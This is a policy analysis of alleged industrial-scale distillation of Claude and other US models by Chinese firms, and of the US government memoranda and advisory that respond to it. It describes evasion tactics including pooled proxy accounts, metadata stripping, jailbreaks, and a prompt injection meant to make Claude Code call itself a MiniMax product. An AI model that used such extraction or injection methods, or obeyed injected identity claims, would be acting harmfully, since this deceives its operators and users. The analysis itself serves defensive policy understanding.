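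DeepSeek is the first and best-known company on Anthropic's list, but it accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, which is fewer than the judgments behind the reward model in DeepSeek's published work on R1. That reward model used 66,000 pairs at four judgments per pair, which took at least 264,000 judgments. A developer can get something useful from 150,000 good answers but couldn't build most of a frontier model from them.

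MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to assess because one programming task can take an agent dozens of exchanges. At an assumed 50 per task, they would yield 260,000 trajectories, about 70 times as many as *SWE-Next* used to train its student model.

The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. A programmer working with a coding agent could reach that number within days, so an average account would not have stood out by volume alone. But Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average.

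Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by the pattern of requests across accounts. In its example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look like someone collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

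Some of the requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude rewrite questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism to be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

MiniMax's is the only one of the three cases that Anthropic caught before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. The speed of the switch is good evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, but weaker evidence of distillation. MiniMax used Claude to write software, and any company doing that would want the newer model.

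Anthropic mostly accused the three companies of breaking its own rules. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused them of violating corporate law, but the passage it quotes refers only to Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

### Resellers and pools of accounts

Proxy resellers spread a developer's requests over a large pool of accounts. Anthropic calls these pools "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The accounts are on both Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, so neither Anthropic nor any one cloud provider sees all the traffic.

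One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the gray market, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the many people in China who buy American AI through such resellers, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they use up free trial credits and split subscriptions among several buyers. Some cheat by charging for a frontier model and supplying a cheaper one.

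This makes the number of accounts a poor measure of distillation, because an account in a reseller's pool may carry a laboratory's prompts and a student's homework on the same day. Anthropic has to sort individual requests by their content and metadata to arrive at a figure for one company. It has not published an error rate for this sorting.

### Alibaba and the September figures

In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic said that the largest known distillation attack on its models had been carried out by operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Tom's Hardware reports that the letter arrived before a committee hearing on AI. The alleged attack involved nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation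 campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic dated the campaign from April 22 to June 5. According to Uren, it called the campaign "brazen" because the White House had committed itself to fighting distillation only weeks before. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign began a day before Kratsios sent his April memorandum, so it can't have started in defiance of that memorandum, though it continued for six weeks afterward. It ended on the day Trump signed NSPM-11. The accusation became public almost three weeks later, too late to have been a public reason for NSPM-11.

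The reported numbers grew again on September 10, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from these totals.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
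| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek, which had made up a marginal share of the earlier count, reached more than 80 times its earlier figure in two weeks. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day. That is roughly 850 requests per account in one day, more than the February accounts averaged over entire campaigns.

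Some of this increase probably reflects better detection, and the exchanges served different purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The 190 million exchanges therefore measure unauthorized use, and could have produced a much smaller number of training examples.

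Anthropic's two reports on Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. In June it counted over 25,000 accounts. In September it described two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts, and did not give the size of the other. The periods covered by the reports overlap by five weeks, and Anthropic does not say how much of the 28.8 million is included in the 151 million.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. Zhipu sought to extract cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM 5.3. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which are not publicly available. In its June letter, the company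 had warned that distillation would help Chinese companies match the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, but without attempts on Mythos itself, they would have to do so by distilling Anthropic's weaker models.

### The trade in conversation logs

A developer can also distill Claude without querying it, by training on logs bought from resellers. Resellers handle the questions and the answers, and many keep copies. Uren says that selling these logs to Chinese model makers is one way resellers fund their low prices. The people who wrote the questions usually don't know about the sales.

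Anthropic said that SenseTime, an AI company best known for image recognition, bought such transcripts from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that relayed users' requests to Claude. Anthropic normally couldn't detect such a purchase, because the buyer never connects to its servers. It probably learned of this one because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor the training.

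Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that its purpose is to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but Anthropic describes only what the service sells and who is behind it. MiniMax could also be running the reseller to make money, and it would have little reason to offer Chinese models because customers in China don't need a middleman to use them.

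Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions with its MiMo models and ran them again through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to attract foreign programmers for this purpose, and notes that most of the traffic came just as the trial was ending. The sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, who wrote in at least a dozen languages.

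The companies have also taken this problem to the authorities. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported on September 18 that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that the purchase of other people's conversations is still hard to catch. Banning accounts could only help by closing the resellers that produce new conversation logs, since it does nothing about logs already sold. Uren expects the resellers to adapt to anything short of a complete ban because they make so much money.

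### The companies' interests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI models, and the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic name are their competitors. In its article on the OpenAI memo, Bloomberg described distillation as a possible business threat to OpenAI and Anthropic because many Chinese models are free to download or use, while the two companies have to earn back billions of dollars in investment from paying customers. Customers may also be more willing to pay for an American model if they believe a Chinese one is a stolen copy without the original's safeguards.

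Anthropic has a policy interest too. It says in its February report that it has "consistently supported export controls" on chips, and it uses the findings to argue for them. DeepSeek's success with fewer and older chips had led many to conclude that the controls were failing. Anthropic replies that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The argument was timely because Trump had decided at the end of 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

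The February figures are weak evidence for this, because they show that three companies collected answers from Claude but not how much those answers improved their models. The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek, which had started the debate over export controls but accounted for only 1% of the exchanges. The argument can also be used against chip controls, because the more distillation makes up for missing chips, the less effective the controls are.

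In its June letter, Anthropic asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs and noted that Alibaba has a stock listing in New York. Anthropic had reason to prefer penalties for foreign companies over limits on its own sales, because its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were under US export controls until the end of June. Uren thinks those controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models.

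OpenAI also connects its commercial plans with national security. In a May 26 letter to congressional leaders, it called frontier AI systems "strategic assets" and urged attention to the country's supply of computing power, of which it is one of the largest users. Google's interest is less obvious. It sells a distillation service to its cloud customers, so it has reason to present the technique as legitimate, and its threat report includes an invitation to book a demonstration of its security products.

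Chinese commentators emphasize these motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who says Anthropic is defending a monopoly. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

### How strong the evidence is

The companies have an interest in the outcome, but their accusations could still be true. Some of what they reported is embarrassing to them, and a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer it. OpenAI in effect admitted that a year of countermeasures had not stopped DeepSeek, and Anthropic's count rose nearly twelvefold after it announced new defenses.

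The larger problem is that outside researchers cannot check the totals, because the accusers have not published the logs behind them. They could not easily do so, since the logs contain customers' data and would show distillers how to avoid detection.

How far the companies' reports can be trusted depends on the claim. Logs are good evidence that many accounts belong to one operator, because shared payments, identical prompts and simultaneous activity are unlikely to be coincidences. Linking that operator to a particular company takes more inference. A match with a senior employee's public profile is strong evidence if the metadata is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the person was acting on the company's orders. The purpose of the requests is even less certain, because AI companies also query competitors' models to compare them with their own, and their programmers use those models for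 everyday work.

An API provider usually can't see whether its answers ended up in a finished model. Anthropic could see more than usual in September because several of the companies had used Claude to write the software that processed Claude's answers. That would explain how Anthropic can name particular versions of Qwen and report why Zhipu's staff changed targets. It still hasn't released the material that would let anyone else confirm these claims.

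Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's February findings. This is fair for DeepSeek, since two companies with separate logs described similar evasion by the same developer. But the memo's specific allegations concern DeepSeek, so they add little to the case against Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for 99% of Anthropic's count. Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its attributions but does not identify the partners or the cases.

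The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies two days before Anthropic published its September report. Anthropic named seven, including five of the same companies. Only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic had been passing its findings to the authorities since at least February, so the overlap makes the shared names more credible only to the extent that the agencies had their own evidence.

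## What the White House memoranda order

Two White House documents deal with unauthorized distillation. Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of it in NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026, and promised in general terms that the government would respond. Six weeks later, in NSPM-11, Trump ordered officials to act by a deadline but did not repeat the accusation.

### The accusation in NSTM-4

Kratsios wrote that the US government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reprints the passage. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

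He did not accuse any company by name, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) notes. IAPS reads the passage as confirmation that the government has information about such attacks, but the wording also fits what Anthropic and Google reported in February about fraudulent accounts and attempts to expose hidden reasoning. After the memorandum came out, Just Security wrote that the debate had so far relied on the companies' own disclosures.

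Distillation does not require breaking into a network, but some press coverage made the charge sound like hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks.

Kratsios objected only to distillation that is both unauthorized and "industrial-scale". He accepted distillation as a normal way to make smaller models, and IAPS notes that he also recognized its role in developing open-weight ones. Since the companies' terms of service determine what is authorized, the companies largely decide what the government will regard as an attack. None of his four commitments contains a threshold for "industrial-scale". Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would presumably qualify, and the 5,000 answers that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took from o1 presumably would not.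 It is less clear whether the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would qualify.

He also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The harm he described is that they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". This harm is mainly commercial, because a customer who relies on benchmark scores may choose the cheaper model. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

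Kratsios also made a security argument, writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models." According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, he added that it lets them remove mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral and truthful. "Deliberately" is probably an overstatement, since a model trained by distillation usually loses the original model's safeguards without anyone removing them. The claim about ideology has more direct support, because Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek used Claude to rewrite political questions so that Chinese censors would accept them.

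Despite these concessions, the memorandum's tone is sharp. Kratsios wrote that there is "nothing innovative about systematically extracting and copying the innovations of American industry", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. He also attacked the use of the word "open" for models built this way. Several of the Chinese developers that American companies accuse of distillation are known mainly for their open-weight models. Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai see American unease about China's open-source models as the real reason for the campaign against distillation.

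### Four commitments without dates

Kratsios connected his response to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which speaks of "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". He committed the administration to four things:

- It will share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved".
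- It will help the companies coordinate with one another against the attacks.
- It will work with industry on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" large-scale distillation.
- It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Kratsios assigned none of these to a particular agency and set no dates for them.

Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is an obstacle to the promised coordination. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, says the exchange remains limited because the companies are unsure what the law allows. When the government faced the same worry about hacking in 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.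 Congress wrote that position into law a year later.

Just Security and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, want a similar statement for distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records, also makes companies hesitate. Kratsios could not change either law by memorandum.

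The best practices can probably do more to identify and mitigate distillation than to remediate it, because a company that discovers a campaign can close the accounts but cannot recover the answers its model has already given.

Experts disagree most about the promise to "explore" measures. IAPS calls the memorandum "a meaningful first step" but criticizes it for giving no detail on how the administration would hold anyone accountable or enforce its decisions. Uren (2026) is harsher in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. He grants that the promised steps are "reasonable and will make some difference" but compares them to the ineffective measures Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

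Just Security defends the vague wording. It argues that the aim is to make Chinese developers stop, so the president should be free to hold back a penalty or trade it for better conduct. An automatic penalty would leave him nothing to bargain with. This is reasonable, but the developers have to believe that the penalty will come, and a promise to explore measures gives them little reason to. Just Security concedes that the powers will deter no one until the government uses them or credibly threatens to.

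Uren and IAPS both fault Kratsios for leaving chips out of his April memorandum. IAPS also wanted him to deal with Chinese developers who rent American chips in other countries' data centers. Uren suspected that Kratsios left chips out because Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing and a quarrel over them could have upset the summit. That may explain the April omission, but it is a weaker explanation for why NSPM-11 doesn't mention export controls either, since Trump signed it in June, three weeks after the summit.

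### The order in section 4(c) of NSPM-11

In Section 4(c) of the White House text, Trump orders officials to develop partnerships with companies, lists forms of help the partnerships may include, and tells agencies to coordinate their contacts with industry.

Four officials have to act: the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. Government Executive (2026) names the Secretary of War as Pete Hegseth and the NSA director as General Joshua Rudd. Rudd is not among the memorandum's fifteen addressees, but his agency is part of Hegseth's department.

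The words "through the AI Security Center" come directly after the NSA director in the list. They could apply to all four officials or only to Rudd, whose agency runs the center. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, treats the partnerships as a task for the center. If the words apply only to Rudd, the Energy Department could approach companies by itself. Trump seems to have expected several agencies to do so, because he told them to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies, though only "when practicable".

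The officials must also consult Kratsios but do not need his approval.

The officials had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to "develop partnerships". Trump did not specify how many, whether they had to be in writing, or what they should achieve. He also did not ask for a report, although elsewhere in NSPM-11 he required that a strategy on AI security go to four senior White House officials for review. A few loose arrangements would therefore satisfy the order, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the officials had complied.

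### Which companies might be willing

A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), confirms that taking part is voluntary. Cloud providers could join as well as AI developers, and they would be useful because they see traffic that the developers do not. According to CNAS, Amazon Web Services guarantees its customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a distillation campaign that uses Claude through Amazon.

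CNAS expects less cooperation from routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many models. These services earn more when they process more requests and have little reason of their own to look for distillers. Proxy resellers will not volunteer. The partnerships will therefore tend to attract the companies that were already trying to stop distillation.

Even those companies have reasons to hesitate, because the NSA would see their weaknesses in one program while helping to evaluate their models in another. Under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, the NSA director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers can submit to the government before release. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations.

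In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government depends on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In his reading, the government therefore offers AI companies contracts and help with security, including against distillation. In return, it demands that no vendor be able to switch off or alter a system that the military uses.

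This exchange can be difficult, as in the case of Anthropic, which has published more about distillation than any other company. The Pentagon is now supposed to offer security help to companies like Anthropic, but it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

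NSPM-11 lets agencies make exceptions to its rule on ending contracts with vendors that repeatedly act against its policies, for reasons that include "threat intelligence sharing." An exception can last up to a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. An agency could cancel a company's other contracts but keep one for exchanging information about distillers.

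### What the partnerships may include

The officials have to form partnerships, but they can choose what to put in them. Trump introduced the list of possible help with the words "may include", so the officials can leave out any item or add others. The items also differ a good deal in how useful they would be against distillation:

- Sharing threat intelligence means telling a company who is attacking it and how. Three days before Trump signed NSPM-11, CNAS recommended that the NSA do this for AI developers and cloud providers. The agency could tell them who is behind anonymous accounts, which servers and businesses the resellers depend on, and which campaigns belong together. Each company sees only its own traffic, so it would have trouble finding this out alone.
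- In a joint red-team exercise, specialists play the part of the attacker. They might open a few hundred false accounts, collect answers suitable for training, and see how long the company takes to notice. They could just as well spend the exercise trying to break into its servers, which would test its defenses against theft but not against distillation.
- Personnel vetting means checking the backgrounds of employees. It protects mainly against insiders who might steal weights. It could help against distillation indirectly if it led to security clearances, because staff with clearances could read secret reports about distillers. CNAS recommends clearances for a small number of employees who investigate abuse and threats. Horizon warns that the clearances intelligence agencies require can take a year or more, far longer than Trump's 120 days.
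- Joint security research is meant for work that companies "cannot undertake alone". Trump gave no examples. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and facilities for classified work, which is probably one reason for including its secretary. According to Horizon, Anthropic and the department ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret setting in 2024.
- Better physical and cyber security for data centers protects chips and weights from intruders but does nothing against distillers.
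- Technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners" refers to help for companies that supply the military. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that houses the AI Security Center, offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a defense contract or access to the department's non-public information. Some leading AI companies probably qualify already, because the department announced agreements with eight of them in May. The offer would be worth most to a developer without such a contract.

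CNAS had also proposed modeling help for AI companies on the NSA's support for military suppliers. It liked that this work is mostly unclassified, since few AI companies have the cleared staff or secure rooms that secret material requires. The two texts are so close in date that the idea was probably already circulating in Washington.

The officials have even more freedom on distillation, because the order mentions it only as one example of a threat. They must help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies, including from malicious distillation attacks". Partnerships made up mostly of staff checks and data center inspections would poorly address what Kratsios described in April, but the officials could still argue that they had carried out much of the order.

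### Foreign intelligence, security practices and a secret annex

In section 4(e), Trump tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, including the technology itself, its uses and foreign governments' AI policies. This intelligence could fill the largest gap in the companies' evidence by showing whether their models' answers ended up in finished Chinese models. A spy agency with sources inside a developer might learn this and whether Chinese officials knew, but it would probably keep most of the findings secret.

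The same section tells the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working on these threats with allies and sharing the intelligence with them "as appropriate". Allies matter because many resellers route traffic through other places. When CNAS scanned the internet for two programs that resellers commonly use, it found them disproportionately often in Hong Kong and Singapore. Neither official has a deadline under 4(e).

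Section 5(e) requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to develop a joint strategy and guidance on "baseline AI security practices" within 120 days. The departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury help them.

Trump gives the NSA director this task under his "National Manager" authorities. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs National Security Memorandum to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the National Manager uses the NSA's expertise to help protect sensitive government networks across federal departments. The role doesn't cover the servers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to serve the public. The practices are likewise for the "national security enterprise", which NSPM-11 defines as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn NSPM-11's general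 policies into contract requirements, so the practices could still affect companies that sell to the government.

Section 3(d) provides for a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, "to address sensitive national security issues". Trump didn't publicly assign it to anyone or describe its subject further. It could contain instructions about China or action against distillers, so readers can't tell from the public text alone what NSPM-11 omits.

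| Provision | Who acts | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4: share information, help companies coordinate, develop best practices, explore accountability | The administration, with no agency assigned | None | Statement of intent |
| NSPM-11, 4(c): partnerships with companies | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director; they consult Kratsios | October 3, 2026 | Order to officials, voluntary for companies; the forms of help are optional |
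| NSPM-11, 4(e): intelligence on foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence, with the intelligence agencies | None | Order to officials |
| NSPM-11, 4(e): strategy for allies | Secretary of State, consulting the Director of National Intelligence | None | Order to officials; sharing "as appropriate" |
| NSPM-11, 5(e): baseline security practices | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director, with three other departments | October 3, 2026 | Order to officials; covers government agencies; White House review before publication |
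| NSPM-11, 3(d): classified annex | No official assigned publicly | September 3, 2026 | Secret |

### What the public text leaves out

NSPM-11 mentions "adversaries" and "competitors" but never China, although The Next Web calls the Chinese campaigns "the explicit concern" of the paragraph on partnerships. The general wording is useful because companies can ask for help against a distiller from any country. OpenAI had told Congress that some of the distillation on its platform came from Russia.

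NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, including "robustness" and "steerability", but not "malicious distillation attack". Its definition of "AI security" doesn't help much, because it refers to protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. A distiller leaves the model intact and available, and mostly collects answers that the company agreed to sell. Distillation threatens confidentiality only when the distiller obtains something hidden, such as a reasoning trace.

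CNAS offers a fuller definition of what it calls adversarial distillation. In short, it means extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorized access, to build AI for a foreign adversary or for a company under its jurisdiction. An American startup that secretly distilled GPT would fall outside this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a Chinese developer that only buys other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the buyer never uses Claude to get them. The NSA could face both cases when it decides which campaigns to tell companies about. The missing definition matters less because NSPM-11 contains no penalties.

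Companies have no new duties either. They do not have to report distillation to the government, verify who their customers are or share data with one another. Crowell & Moring wonders whether another voluntary part of NSPM-11, a reserve of outside AI experts, could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon. The partnerships could become one too.

There is also no new money, and staff may be scarce. Horizon writes that some agencies with important roles in Trump's June directives have only a handful of full-time employees working on AI.

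Of the promises Kratsios made in April, the order addresses information sharing most directly. Joint exercises and research could contribute to best practices, but Trump did not ask the officials to write any for industry. He also left out coordination among the companies and measures against foreign actors. CNAS had wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the best practices because it already works with AI developers on voluntary testing. Horizon says the Commerce Department's absence from NSPM-11 surprised some observers.

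### How the Biden memorandum protected AI

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which also had a section on protecting American AI from foreign intelligence. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals. He listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used. He did not list distillation, which DeepSeek's R1 made a prominent issue in Washington after its release three months later.

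Biden also warned more broadly about "critical technical artifacts", intellectual property that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use powerful AI. A few million well-chosen answers from a frontier model could arguably do that when used for distillation, though the model's developer supplies them through its ordinary service.

Biden's orders focused more on finding weaknesses than on helping particular companies. His National Security Council staff and the intelligence director's office had 90 days to recommend how to improve intelligence on foreign threats to American AI. Within 180 days, the intelligence director's office had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies,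 to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to secrets about training AI.

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the supply chain list or the instruction on foreign investment. The committee can still consider such risks, because Biden's instruction built on a 2022 executive order that NSPM-11 does not rescind. NSPM-11 also explicitly mentions distillation and lists practical help, whereas Biden set only a general policy of giving "appropriate Government assistance" to those outside government.

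Trump also changed the job of the NSA's AI Security Center by making it the channel for security partnerships. Biden had told it to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and to join other agencies in publishing advice on AI vulnerabilities. Under Biden, developers dealt mainly with the AI Safety Institute for voluntary safety testing. That civilian office in the Commerce Department has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSA's center can draw on intelligence that a civilian office would not have, but it may also have to withhold more of what it knows from the companies it is supposed to help.

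In its fact sheet, the White House justified replacing Biden's memorandum by criticizing "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. It did not cite the protection of models. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the policies as a whole. He thinks the main problem is credibility, because he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out what it has written about accountability and the rule of law. The partnerships need that trust more than most of the memorandum does, because a company that doubts the government's intentions can decline to take part.

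## How the government shares what it knows with AI companies

The main public product of the two memoranda is the September advisory, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies by name. The agencies cite both NSPM-11 and NSTM-4, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In April, Kratsios had promised to tell American companies about the tactics and actors behind large-scale distillation, and the agencies did so publicly.

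The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, a label for information that recipients may share freely. Two days later, WaterISAC, the group through which water utilities exchange security warnings, published a summary in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). But companies with frontier models to protect may need details that the agencies would not publish.

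US officials had already accused some of the six companies. Just Security writes that on April 24 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates this accusation to July, while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. In September the agencies also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each company had used.

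### The six companies

The agencies say the companies have taken a total of billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table summarizes their account of each company. The details on Z.AI come from *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Company | Period | US models used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 | To train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, agent functions, answering questions, and creative and workplace writing |
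| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from all four American families, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and GPT-oss-20b | To train Kimi K2 (with GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (with Fable 5); software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | To improve its models in software engineering, customer service, and creating images and characters |
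| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | To improve M2 in reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5); GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and its Codex version, and the Pro and Mini versions of GPT-5 | Better coding and agent functions in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | To develop step-by-step reasoning |

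Claude is the only model family that all six companies used. GPT appears in five of the lists, Gemini in three and Grok in two. Chinese developers may prefer Claude, which is popular for programming, but the pattern could also mean that Anthropic gave the agencies more information than its competitors did.

The agencies give at most rough totals for individual companies. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot made millions of queries and Z.AI distilled "billions of tokens". DeepSeek's published training set for its six small R1 models had about 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could be enough to fine-tune a model for reasoning, though that is a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a base model.

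MiniMax also used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies don't explain why, but answers in which Claude called itself a MiniMax model would presumably need less cleaning before MiniMax trained on them.

### Access routes and recommendations

The companies reached American models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, proxy resellers, shared premium subscriptions, and aggregators that automatically remove identifying details. SecureWorld reports that StepFun grouped its employees' accounts into pools and spread the work among them. Central software chose a route for each request by price and availability, and switched routes when an American company blocked one. Some of the companies tested the quality of the answers to check whether a provider had started tampering with them.

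The agencies sorted most of these methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. SecureWorld takes this as a sign that the government wants companies to treat distillation as an attack by an adversary rather than a business dispute. Four of the methods were not in the catalog, including the automatic removal of metadata and the software that finds the cheapest route.

The agencies recommend three measures to American AI companies:

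- They should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance and a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business.
- They should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- They should share intelligence with one another, with cloud platforms and with aggregators, because a distiller who spreads requests across all of them may not stand out on any one.

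The advice on changing answers drew the most criticism, because the agencies want companies to change them without telling the suspected user. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warns that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't find out why.

SecureWorld notes that the agencies' advice on sharing intelligence doesn't specify who would organize the exchange or what legal protection participants would have.

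### Problems with the dates and names

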